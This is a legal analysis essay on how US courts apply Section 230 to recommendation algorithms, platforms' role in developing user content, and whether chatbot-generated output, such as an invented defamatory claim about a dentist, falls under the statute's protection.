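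Some judges also doubt the comparison between recommendation algorithms and editors. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge pushed back when Meta likened Instagram's design to a newspaper's choice of front page, according to Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*. Instagram assembles a different feed for each user, while a newspaper's front page is the same for every reader. Whether this difference matters depends on why the law protects publishers. If it protects them because they cannot check everything they carry, the case for protecting a personalized feed is as strong as the case for protecting a front page, and probably stronger.

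### The feed as the platform's own speech

TikTok's personalized feed, the For You Page, showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves on camera. She tried the challenge and died. Citing Section 230, a trial judge dismissed her mother's suit, but the Third Circuit revived it in August 2024. The law firm Rieders Travis reproduces the opinion.

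Judge Patty Shwartz based her opinion in *Anderson v. TikTok* on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that summer about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could remove and rank posts. The Court explained that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards and guidelines to decide which posts a feed will display and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. Shwartz extended that reasoning to Section 230. If selecting videos is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, she wrote, "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too" (quoted by TeachPrivacy). Section 230 covers only information from another provider, so it did not protect TikTok's recommendation. She suggested in a footnote that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching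 for it.

The choice to publish someone else's words can be the publisher's own expression without making the words its own. When a newspaper editor prints a reader's letter, the First Amendment protects the choice of letter as the newspaper's expression, but the newspaper is also liable for the reader's words because it published them. Subsection (c)(1) removes that liability for online services, and it would remove very little if choosing a user's words turned them into the service's own.

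Shwartz's reasoning would also bring back much of *Stratton Oakmont*. *Moody* concerned choices made under content guidelines, and Prodigy's guidelines had counted against it in *Stratton Oakmont*. Critics quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* object that any service that curates posts would gain First Amendment protection and lose Section 230 protection. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* likewise describes the two protections as "inversely related" under the decision.

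Shwartz's argument still has some merit, because TikTok alone made the selection, and a selection is separate from the post selected. If the forum's alert to its reader had begun with "Confirmed", the company would be responsible for that word, as it would be for its own headline. But a bare recommendation conveys little more than "you may like this", and the video injured Nylah, not that message. Her mother's real complaint is that TikTok pushed a lethal video at a child, and that complaint depends on both what someone else's video showed and what TikTok did with it.

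That complaint fits better with the argument that recommending isn't publishing, or with distributor liability. Judge Paul Matey, writing separately in *Anderson*, favored the publisher-distributor distinction. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) also accepts the outcome but doubts the reasoning. Even Nelson, who is sympathetic to *Anderson*, conceded in the Rohingya case that whether something is speech under the First Amendment and whether it is first-party content under Section 230 are distinct questions, and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court has reconciled them.

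Shwartz's premise is uncertain too. As Nelson noted, the majority in *Moody* did not decide whether a feed that only maximizes engagement is expressive, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether it is in a separate opinion. In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find "interesting" are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. If the judge is right, *Anderson* would, oddly, deny Section 230 protection to platforms that base recommendations on what people ought to see but preserve it for those that show whatever holds people's attention.

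Nelson wants to wait for a case about a personalized feed, or one in which a platform promotes posts for its own editorial reasons. Berzon sees no difference between these feeds and the cruder one in Myanmar, because she regards any recommendation, even one made by hand, as the platform's own message. Her position avoids the odd consequence, but it would also apply to an employee's list of the week's best posts.

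*Dyroff* remains the law in the Ninth Circuit for now. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (November 2026), a trafficking victim claimed that Instagram's algorithms encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable people. Another Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 barred this claim and that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*. It also treated the lack of age checks at sign-up as a publisher's decision, but let a claim about Instagram's reporting tools proceed. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later panels.

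### The Buffalo shooting

New York's courts considered the same arguments after a gunman killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022. Survivors and relatives brought four lawsuits claiming that social media companies had built addictive products that fed the gunman racist conspiracy theories.

In July 2025, a New York intermediate appeals court dismissed the claims in *Patterson v. Meta* by three votes to two. The majority held that using recommendation algorithms did not "deprive those defendants of their status as publishers" (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2025), and that the First Amendment protects the feeds as editorial decisions. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) describes the case as one of a growing number of decisions that disagree with *Anderson*. The majority drew on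 *Moody*, as Shwartz had, but treated a feed as both the platform's own expression and the publication of other people's posts, like a newspaper's letters page. It also warned that the opposite ruling would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it". That is hard to believe, because the Third Circuit had adopted that rule eleven months earlier and TikTok was still operating in Pennsylvania.

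The state's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on November 23, 2026, but mostly for other reasons. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the claims against Meta, Google's parent company and Reddit failed because the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of their platforms' design. The claims against Amazon, its streaming service Twitch, Discord and 4chan failed because the complaints did not identify any addictive features on those services. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) had described the case as being about whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, but the majority did not decide that question for Meta, Google's parent company or Reddit.

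Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, stresses how little the unsigned six-paragraph opinion settles. A footnote limits the ruling to cases in which the features allegedly harmed the attacker, not the plaintiffs. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote for the majority, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged addictive design. She disagreed with them on causation, because the gunman had researched and planned the killings at length. She also wrote that the state's existing test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", does little to show whether what modern platforms do counts as such a function. A New York child who sues over her own addiction could therefore find four of the seven judges receptive, at least on whether the product was defective.

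### The Supreme Court's silence

The US Supreme Court has had one full chance to resolve the disagreement, in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued Google, claiming that YouTube had recommended videos by the terrorist group ISIS. The Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021) had covered that suit and two others, including *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which concerned an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez* and *Taamneh* and decided them on the same day in May 2023.

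*Taamneh* was about the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to a terrorist attack. The justices held unanimously that the plaintiffs had not alleged that kind of help. The platforms' algorithms matched ISIS videos to interested users just as they matched everything else, and the companies had mostly been passive. The Court then declined to address Section 230 in *Gonzalez* because the complaint appeared to state little or no valid claim after *Taamneh*, and it sent the case back.

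In *Taamneh*, the Court decided what counts as aiding terrorism, not who counts as a publisher, but lawyers sometimes treat the decision as support for immunity. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), for example, reads it as endorsing the idea that a neutral algorithm is a pipe that carries other people's content. The decision is of limited use against a negligence claim like the one brought by Nylah's mother, who has to prove only that TikTok failed to take reasonable care, not that it knowingly assisted anyone.

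The Court appears not to have taken a Section 230 case since. It declined to hear *M.P.* and the Canadian boy's suit against Grindr in 2025, as it had *Force* in 2020. The Ninth Circuit might act sooner, because the Rohingya plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. In *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*, partoftheappeal counted ten of the 31 eligible judges as leaning toward a narrower reading, six as leaning against it, and 15 as unknown. Eleven judges would hear the case, most of them drawn at random, so the count is only a rough guide. The case is also an awkward choice for rehearing, because the trial judge dismissed it as filed too late and the panel never decided whether that was correct.

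### From selecting to composing

In all of these cases, a person had written the post or made the video before the software processed it. The judges who protect recommendations rely on that fact. Droney wrote that services have immunity when they "arrange and transmit information provided by others", and the *Dyroff* court protected recommendations because they were not content themselves. A chatbot's answer, however, is content. If someone asks about the dentist and the model composes an accusation about needles, there may be no earlier post for it to have arranged or transmitted, so a judge could fully agree with *Force* and still have to decide who provided the accusation.

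AI developers therefore have more to lose than to gain from this dispute. If recommending another person's video counts as the platform's own speech, a company whose model writes the words will struggle to attribute them to someone else. The company could try to avoid *Anderson* by arguing that the output is not its own expression, as the California judge held for predictive feeds, but it would still need to identify another person who provided the information.

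Quinn Emanuel expects the split over recommendations to matter for systems that generate original content. Justice Gorsuch distinguished generating content from selecting it at the *Gonzalez* argument, but many products now do both. The forum's software might rank the posts about the dentist, which *Force* would protect, and then add a line above them reading "Neighbors report that this dentist reuses needles". Crowell lists summaries of user reviews among the outputs that courts may treat as new content. In this example, only one neighbor made the accusation, but the software's summary implies that several did.

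## When a service counts as an author of the content

The forum's summary line about needles raises the third part of the three-part test, whether the information came from another provider. A service that helped to develop a post cannot claim that the post came from another provider, so most of the argument is about the word "develop". If sorting or formatting a post counted as developing it, every website would be a co-author of everything it shows, and Section 230 would protect almost nobody. If only writing the post counted, "develop" would add nothing to "create". Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question use a test the Ninth Circuit set out in 2008, which falls between these extremes.

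### The menus and the comment box

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one, and had about 150,000 active listings. Before searching or posting, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, choosing from menus that the company had written. Someone looking for a room, for instance, had to say whether they would live with "Straight or gay" males, only straight males, only gay males, or no males. The site displayed these answers on a profile page and used them to filter its listings and emails, so it didn't tell gay men about rooms whose owners had excluded them. The form ended with a blank box for "Additional Comments", in which some subscribers asked for white roommates and one wrote that they were "NOT looking for black muslims".

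In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (9th Cir. 2008), two fair-housing groups claimed that the company was doing online what the law forbids a housing broker to do in person. Judge Kozinski, writing for eight of eleven judges, examined each part of the site separately. The company had written the questions, so Section 230 did not protect it for asking them. Subscribers chose their answers, but the company required them to answer and supplied the only possible answers, so it had helped to develop the profiles. Kozinski compared this to a broker telling a client to say whether he is Jewish or find another broker. The search and email systems also lost protection, because they used those answers to hide listings.

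Section 230 still protected the company from liability for what subscribers wrote in the comment box. The company published the comments as written, did not tell subscribers what to put in them, and could not have separated lawful preferences from unlawful ones without reading every essay. The groups argued that the earlier questions implied that discriminatory comments were welcome, but Kozinski thought the implication was too weak to make the company responsible for them. So if a subscriber picked "straight males" from the menu and typed "white males" in the box, the company was partly responsible for the first preference but not the second, although the second is at least as offensive.

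Kozinski's test is now known as material contribution. A service develops content only by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", not by improving or adding to it in other ways. In his examples, an operator who corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length stays protected if the message turns out to be libelous. An operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" has no protection, because the edit created the libel. The service must therefore have contributed to the particular feature that the plaintiff says makes the content unlawful. In this case that feature was the discriminatory preference, and in a defamation case it is the false and damaging statement.

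Judge Margaret McKeown, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the statute's definition does not mention unlawfulness. A menu for selecting a subscriber's sex works the same way as one for selecting a city, so in her view either both develop information or neither does. She also thought the test took the questions in the wrong order, because a judge would have to consider whether the content was illegal before deciding whether the defense applied.

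The usual reply is that the judge needs to look only at what the plaintiff alleges. That makes the test workable, but it also lets a mistaken allegation defeat the defense, as happened to Roommate.com. In 2012, in the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC*, Kozinski himself concluded that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a person to share one's home. The company had lost its Section 230 protection because it was held to have contributed to a violation that did not exist, and it spent four more years in court before it won.

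### Asking for the illegal part

A service can contribute to illegality without writing anything. From 2003 to 2006 the company Accusearch sold telephone records through its website, Abika.com. When a customer placed an order, Accusearch passed it to an outside researcher, who sent back a list of the calls made from someone else's phone. Federal law forbids phone companies to disclose such records without the subscriber's consent, so the researchers nearly always had to use fraud or theft to get them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued, and a trial judge ordered Accusearch to give up almost $200,000 in profits.

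In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (2009), Accusearch argued that it had made nothing new, since the records came from the phone companies. Judge Harris Hartz of the Tenth Circuit traced "develop" to an Old French word for unwrapping. He reasoned that a photographer develops a picture by bringing out an image already on the film, and that Accusearch had developed the records by exposing them to view. The Digital Media Law Project's *Feeding the Hand that Bites* replied that a flasher would then be "developing" his body. The objection has some force, because any website that displays a post makes it visible.

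Hartz avoided that result by relying on the word "responsible". He wrote that a service is responsible for developing offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". Accusearch had solicited orders for confidential records and paid people to get them. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which America Online (AOL) had bought stock quotations from a vendor and some were wrong. AOL kept its protection because it had not asked for the errors.

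In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, Tymkovich (2009) agreed that Accusearch should lose but thought the majority had stretched both "responsible" and "development" unnecessarily. He would have held that the FTC was suing over how the company obtained the records rather than what they contained. His reasoning is simpler for this case, since buying stolen records is wrong whether or not anyone publishes them. Hartz, writing for the majority, did not adopt it because Accusearch had committed the violation by passing the records on.

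If encouraging users' posts is enough to make a site their author, gossip sites could be liable for what their users submit. TheDirty.com invited anonymous users to send in "dirt", and its operator, Nik Richie, chose which submissions to publish and added remarks. Several posts concerned Sarah Jones, a former Cincinnati Bengals cheerleader. The site did not remove them when she asked, and a jury awarded her more than $300,000, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Siding with Sister Circuits, Sixth Circuit Enforces Immunity Under Communications Decency Act*. The trial judge had refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that Richie had adopted the posts as his own through the site's name and his approving comments (Raysman, 2014).

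The Sixth Circuit threw out the verdict in *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't Recordings* in June 2014. Richie had selected the posts for thedirty.com, but he had not written the statements that Jones called false. Brown adds in *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity* that the submission form only told users to send something in and did not require anything unlawful. Proskauer's *Sixth Circuit Reinforces CDA Immunity* (2014) reports that the court also rejected the theory that a site loses protection by "encouraging" unlawful posts.

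That is in tension with Hartz's wording, but the two results are compatible. Every phone record Accusearch ordered was confidential, so each order was a request for something unlawful. Gossip about a cheerleader may be true, and true gossip is not defamatory, so a request for gossip is not necessarily a request for something unlawful. Richie also wrote his comments after users had written their posts, so his comments could not have prompted those posts. His approval may have encouraged later anonymous users to go further, but the decision gives Jones no remedy against him for that.

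### The app store for cars

The Second Circuit has since taken a broader view of what counts as a contribution. EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port and connects through a phone app to an online library of "tunes", software that reprograms the car. Outside technicians write the tunes, many of which are "delete tunes" that switch off the car's pollution controls. The federal government sued EZ Lynk under the Clean Air Act, and the trial judge dismissed the case because the government had stated in its own complaint that third parties created the software.

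In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), Judge Gerard Lynch of the Second Circuit revived the government's suit over delete tunes, software that disables a vehicle's emissions controls. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk worked with one maker of delete tunes about two years before launching its system in 2016, and with another before the system went on sale. It also allegedly ran a Facebook group with the first maker, where drivers got help installing delete tunes. Lynch thought these facts supported an inference that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers to ensure that their delete tunes would work on its system. He relied on an earlier case in which a marketing network lost Section 230 protection after it recruited and paid affiliates who used fake news sites, and advised them on edits.

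The comparison is not exact, because the complaint does not seem to allege that EZ Lynk paid for the tunes or told anyone what to put in them. App store operators routinely show new devices to outside developers before launch so that the developers' software will be ready. Lynch's reasoning depends on EZ Lynk having known and wanted what these two makers intended to produce. Kozinski had warned judges against finding "development by inference", but Lynch was inferring what had happened, and a judge must draw such inferences in the plaintiff's favor on a motion to dismiss. Lynch added that evidence from discovery might still refute the allegations. Proskauer's *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer* expects the ruling to matter for app stores and possibly for generative AI.

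### Software that reworks what users supply

In the cases discussed so far, people decided what to ask for, publish or promote. In four other cases, software turned users' material into something that looked different. None of the four involved a generative model, but they are the closest precedents for one.

In October 1999 someone in Berlin created a profile of Christianne Carafano, a *Star Trek* actress, on the dating site Matchmaker.com. The site's form had more than fifty multiple-choice questions, and the impostor picked answers such as "looking for a one-night stand". The profile gave Carafano's home address. She received a sexually explicit fax that threatened her and her son, and they stayed away from home for months. She sued for negligence, defamation and invasion of privacy.

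The Ninth Circuit's *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003) held that Section 230 barred Carafano's claims because "no profile has any content until a user actively creates it". That reasoning would also have protected Roommates.com, so Kozinski withdrew the sentence five years later while approving the result. Both sites built profiles from menus. On Roommates.com, users' honest answers were the alleged violation, but Matchmaker's menu did nothing to make Carafano's profile false. An honest user could have picked the same answers, and the libel came entirely from the impostor's decision to give them in Carafano's name.

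Douglas Kimzey, a locksmith near Seattle, received a one-star review on Yelp from a customer who said he had quoted $50 and then tried to charge far more. Kimzey argued that the star rating was Yelp's own statement, since Yelp had designed the stars and the system behind them. In the Ninth Circuit's *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc* (2016), McKeown, who dissented in *Roommates*, wrote for a unanimous panel that a rating which reduces users' scores to "a single, aggregate metric" is still user-generated data. This is right for an average. Although the average is a new statement, since a business with ratings of one and four stars gets a 2.5 that neither customer gave it, anyone with the two ratings can calculate the same number, and if it is misleading, the fault lies in the ratings.

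Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found the words "indecency with a child", followed by an ellipsis and the title of a lawsuit he had once brought. The two phrases came from neighboring entries in a digest of Texas court decisions, and he had nothing to do with the first entry. He sued for $19.2 trillion. Goldman's *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?* notes his argument that Google's algorithm had created the snippet by excerpting the digest.

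The Sixth Circuit's *Colin O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (2016) ruled for Google, describing changes such as removing spaces and altering the font as "automated editorial acts". O'Kroley's best point concerned an ellipsis that joined his name to someone else's crime, but the ellipsis was already in the digest's own preview and Google had only reproduced it. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a search engine would be protected if it made such a cut itself. Kozinski's example of the deleted "not" suggests that it would lose its protection, but the passage about automated editing suggests that it would keep it.

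Of these cases, the software added the most to the content in the D.C. Circuit's *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019). People locked out of their homes tend to call the nearest locksmith, so dishonest firms put false local addresses on their websites, and search engines showed those addresses as pins on a map. Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Chief Judge Merrick Garland held that turning a street address into a pin only changes its format, as when a phone's location data becomes a dot on a map. The firm that supplied a false address is responsible for it.

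Some of the dishonest firms gave no address. A website might offer service in the Washington area and list a number with the local 202 area code, and the search engine would place a pin at an arbitrary spot in the city. Garland held that Section 230 protected these pins too, because the firm's own information limited where the pin could go and the algorithm treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

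This is the weakest part of the opinion. A stranded driver who sees a pin on a particular corner will think there is a locksmith there, but the firm had claimed only to serve the city. In *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion*, Goldman (2019) welcomes the ruling but concedes the "faux precision" of such pins. Garland's best defense is that the falsehood that mattered, that the firm was local at all, came from the firm. But a driver who chose the pin two streets away over an honest shop a mile away relied on the exact location, which the software had supplied.

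In a footnote, Garland declined to hold that Section 230 protects everything a company derives from other people's information, and he did not decide when deriving information becomes creating it. At oral argument, the search engines' side suggested that they would be immune even if they had made up the addresses entirely. Garland called this "remarkable" and rejected it because an invented address does not come from another provider.

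### One post in four versions

Suppose a patient reviews a dentist on the town forum: "She overcharged me for a crown. She did not reuse a needle, whatever people say. Two stars." The bill was correct, so the first sentence is false. The dentist sues the company that runs the forum.

If the forum shows the post verbatim, the judge dismisses the suit, as with the original post about needles.

If software cuts the post to its first sentence to fit a small screen, the company is still protected, because the cut does not affect whether the bill was correct. But if the software cuts the second sentence to "She did … reuse a needle", it creates an accusation that the patient had denied. Although the patient wrote every word on the screen, the company contributed what makes the line defamatory, so it is a provider of that accusation under Kozinski's test.

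The forum might instead average the patient's two-star rating with a three-star and a one-star rating, and display a score of 2.0. *Kimzey* protects the score even if a rival dentist posted the one-star rating under a false name, because the rival supplied the falsehood and the company only did the arithmetic. If the company had added the one-star rating itself, it would have no protection for that rating's effect on the score.

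Finally, the software might rewrite the post as "Patient says dentist overcharged for a crown and reused a needle". The judge should treat the two accusations separately. The patient made the one about the bill, and paraphrasing it did not make it any more false. The software added the one about the needle, so the company is responsible for it and has no defense under Section 230, even if most of the sentence was accurate and no employee had read it. Whether a court should analyze text from a generative model in the same way depends on how the statute's words apply to AI output.

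### What "neutral tool" means

Judges often explain these results by calling a feature a "neutral tool". They mean that a service does not develop unlawful content by offering a tool that people can use just as well for lawful purposes, as long as it does not push them toward unlawful ones. Kozinski's example was a search engine used to look for a "white roommate". Hartz compared such a service to the builder of a highway, who is not responsible for a bank robber who escapes on it.

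Goldman points out in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit* that the *Roommates* opinion used the term "neutral tools" five times without defining it. Judges have used the term in two senses. For Kozinski and Hartz, a tool was neutral if it had no connection with what made the content unlawful. Garland also called the map algorithm neutral because it handled every locksmith's information the same way.

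Equal treatment is a poor guide to whether a service counts as an author. Roommates.com showed the same menus to every subscriber and still lost. A program that invented an address for every locksmith, honest or not, would also treat them all alike, but Garland himself would have denied it protection. Equal treatment shows that a company did not single anyone out, which may matter if the plaintiff has to prove intent, but it does not show where a false statement came from.

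Kozinski's sense of "neutral tool" fits the statute better, but it restates the material contribution test without helping to apply it. McKeown raised this problem in 2008, writing that a search engine helps a user who asks for a "single, Christian, female roommate" to discriminate about as much as Roommates.com did. The best answer is that the search engine's user thought of the criterion and typed it, whereas Roommates.com supplied its criteria and made people use them. That answer depends on who provided the unlawful element, and once a judge has determined that, there is no need to ask whether the tool was neutral.

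The phrase also doesn't help much when a company combines many people's information into something that none of them provided. Yelp's average counted as user data, but in a ruling included in Goldman's roundup, a judge held that LiveRamp, a data company, was a provider of the dossiers in its online marketplace. A company can use equally impartial software to compile ratings and dossiers. The difference is that Kimzey complained about what a customer had said of him, while a person who objects to a dossier may object only to the company combining the facts, not to any single fact in it.

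## Whether the statute's words cover AI output

A judge can compare the forum software's summary with the patient's post and see that the software added the accusation about the needle. There may be no such post to compare with a chatbot's answer about the dentist.

In a defamation suit over such an answer, two parts of the three-part test are fairly easy to meet. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) write in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that the statute "almost certainly" counts an online chatbot as an interactive computer service. A defamation claim also treats the company as a publisher. The dispute is about the third part, whether the accusation came from another provider.

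### The argument from "in whole or in part"

Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, argued that the statute does not cover text generated by models like ChatGPT. Section 230 treats a company that helps to develop content, even in part, as a provider of that content, and he found it hard to imagine a court ruling that a model does not help to develop the text it drafts on request. By contrast, Twitter does not write its users' tweets, and most search results only identify pages that already exist. He made an exception for a model that only ranks search results or chooses which passage of a page to highlight.

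The law's two sponsors agree with him. In *The authors of Section 230*, Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote that the statute protects nobody who creates content "even in part", and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". In *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (McCarty Carino, 2023), Cox said there was "no question" that the computer is creating some original content when a chatbot hallucinates (makes something up).

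The sponsors' opinion deserves less weight than their role in passing the statute suggests. Their memories of 1996 have no bearing on language models, so in 2023 they were interpreting the statute as any lawyer would. They also did not address the material contribution test, under which an AI company should lose its protection only if its model contributed what makes the output unlawful.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, uses that test in his 2023 paper *Large Libel Models?*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* reproduces the relevant part. He argues that a program that produces a damaging accusation out of text that contained none contributes to the libel as directly as possible, because it supplies the accusation.

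Volokh accepts that a model takes its words from other people's writing, but he points out that everyone does. Section 230 covers users as well as services, so it protects a blogger who reposts someone else's libel, but not one who assembles a new libel from single words found on different web pages. The comparison is a good one because single words don't accuse anybody of anything, so what matters is who combined them into a libelous statement.

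*This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) raises the possibility that the company could call the model itself the other provider. But the definition covers a "person or entity", and a model is a piece of the company's software. Like a spreadsheet, it isn't an entity separate from the firm that runs it, and its unpredictability doesn't give it a legal existence of its own.

### Software that can "digest" content

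Subsection (f)(4) gives the AI companies a textual argument of their own. The statute counts an "access software provider" as a kind of interactive computer service, and it defines the term to cover providers of software or tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that organize, reorganize or translate it. A digest is shorter than the original, and a translation may not share a word with it. Congress therefore seems to have expected that protected software would sometimes produce text that differed from its input.

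Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed this definition at the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. According to the transcript, he suggested that a company must do more than pick, choose, analyze or digest content to become a content provider, and he gave AI as his example. Artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", he said, and content of that kind "is not protected".

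Gorsuch's remark was more tentative than Perault suggests in citing it as a statement that language models would likely fall outside Section 230. Gorsuch immediately added "let's assume that's right" and used the assumption to ask about YouTube's recommendations. A justice's question also doesn't bind any court. His more useful point, about the "neutral tools" test, was that a program can follow neutral rules and still generate content.

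Justice Brett Kavanaugh used the same definition in a way that helps the companies more. He said that if organizing content makes a website an interactive computer service, it can't also remove the website's protection, because courts don't usually read a statute "to, in essence, defeat itself". Eric Schnapper, the plaintiffs' lawyer, answered that (f)(4) describes only one of the three kinds of service in the statute, and that YouTube belonged to the other two. In 1996 people typically went online with software that CompuServe or Prodigy gave them on diskettes, and he thought Congress had written the definition for that software.

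Schnapper was right about where the words appear. But on his reading a software maker could safely do things that a website could not, and it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that. Kavanaugh's inference is better, though it protects only the activities on the list. Composing and creating are not on it, and "creation" is the first activity in (f)(3)'s definition of a content provider. Subsection (f)(4) is therefore a good reason to protect a model that condenses or translates someone's post, but not one that makes up a post.

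### The user and the training data as the other provider

Jess Miers made a fuller case for coverage in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She described ChatGPT as "entirely driven by third-party input". Users supply the prompts, without which the model produces nothing, and its training text came from third parties on the web. On this account, a chatbot resembles the blank comment box on Roommates.com, and its answers rework third-party material, much as Google's search snippets do. She conceded that a company that hard-coded unlawful answers would probably lose its protection.

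Miers also relied on autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a search. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal trial court in New Jersey rejected a man's complaint about search terms such as "Dennis Obado and criminal". The judge reasoned that a suggestion shows only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with certain words. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) identifies two trial courts that have protected autocomplete on this ground and notes that a language model also works by predicting the next word.

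Language models work in a similar way to search suggestions, but the judge's reasoning doesn't apply to them. In the judge's view, a search suggestion is evidence that somebody has already connected the name with the word. When a language model continues "The dentist was accused of" with "fraud", it has estimated which words are likely in sentences of that kind, which it can do even if nobody has ever connected this dentist with fraud.

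The argument from training data fails for the same reason. Subsection (c)(1) covers information that someone else provided, and the strangers who wrote the training data provided sentences about other people. Miers seems to have recognized this problem. When a reader asked her about a model that reaches a conclusion nobody has published, she replied in the comments that the strongest argument was not "remixing" but that the user who types the query creates the content.

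That is true only if the query contains the content. Someone who asks "Has this dentist ever been in trouble?" has provided only a question. The comment box on Roommates.com displayed what subscribers had typed into it, whereas a chatbot displays something the user has not seen before. Miers quoted Kozinski's statement that a website is immune if it does not encourage or require illegal content, but Volokh answers that Kozinski was writing about sites that republish what users put in. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI has claimed in another context that the "content" of a ChatGPT exchange includes both the prompt and the output, but using one term for both does not show who composed the output.

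Even if Miers had been right about the users and the people who wrote the training data, the company would have gained little. *Sorry Sydney*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, supposes for the sake of argument that those writers, the company and perhaps the user are all "co-creators" of an answer. The company would still have helped to develop it "in whole or in part". This is the most effective reply to Miers, because her evidence points to additional providers, when she needed to show that the company was not a provider.

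Goldman, quoted by Brown, has suggested that the law might end up treating a model and its user as "some kind of co-creators". That could greatly affect how a court divides the blame between them. The Section 230 defense would still fail, because a co-creator is an information content provider under the statute.

The same logic is a problem for one amendment Perault considered, which would delete "in part" from the definition so that only someone responsible for all of a text would count as its provider. He expected this to protect a model that produces something illegal in response to a prompt. But if the user and the company each supplied part of the answer, neither would be responsible for all of it, so it would have no provider. The answer would then fall outside (c)(1), which protects only information that has a provider.

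Miers has since changed her mind. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230's protection. She would prefer a new immunity written for AI. Her conclusion about Section 230 is sounder than her reason for it. A false story about a dentist's needles is a mistake, not an expression of the developer's editorial view. The company is responsible because its software composed the story, just as a newspaper is responsible for a headline its staff got wrong.

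### Why the answer varies with the output

The argument against coverage works only if the model wrote the offending text, and the argument for coverage works only if someone else did. Chatbots both quote and invent text, so neither argument applies to everything they produce. Henderson and colleagues therefore place AI systems on "something like a spectrum", from a search engine that retrieves other people's text to a "creative engine" that writes its own. The Congressional Research Service takes up this idea and adds that the result could differ between uses of the same product or between legal claims about it.

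Newer writing leans against coverage. In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, argues that AI companies are responsible for how their systems combine words and should lose the Section 230 defense whenever the combination creates an accusation that the sources lacked. The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, accepts that a model can contribute materially to "original, unattributable, unlawful speech" but considers such cases narrow. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, described to Fortune (2025) a general argument that courts will extend the protection as far as possible, and mentioned rulings that excuse a company when its algorithm is "content neutral". Decisions such as *Force* fit that description, but users had written the posts in those cases.

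### From quotation to invention

Suppose a patient has falsely claimed on the town forum that the dentist reused a needle, and a chatbot with web search finds the post.

If the chatbot quotes the post and links to it, the patient provided the accusation and the company is protected. This is about as firm as any answer on the subject. Even Schnapper, who wanted a narrow reading of the statute, told the justices that a search engine is not liable for a snippet calling John Doe a shoplifter, because it didn't write that. But software can change the meaning of a quotation by cutting it. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered the question "What should I do during a seizure?" with the part of a medical page that listed what not to do. The website wrote every word, but the system made the advice dangerous by cutting the page where it did, and a court might well hold the company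 responsible for that. A model can also reproduce a passage from its training data without searching for it. The same principle applies, although the company may have trouble showing where the passage came from.

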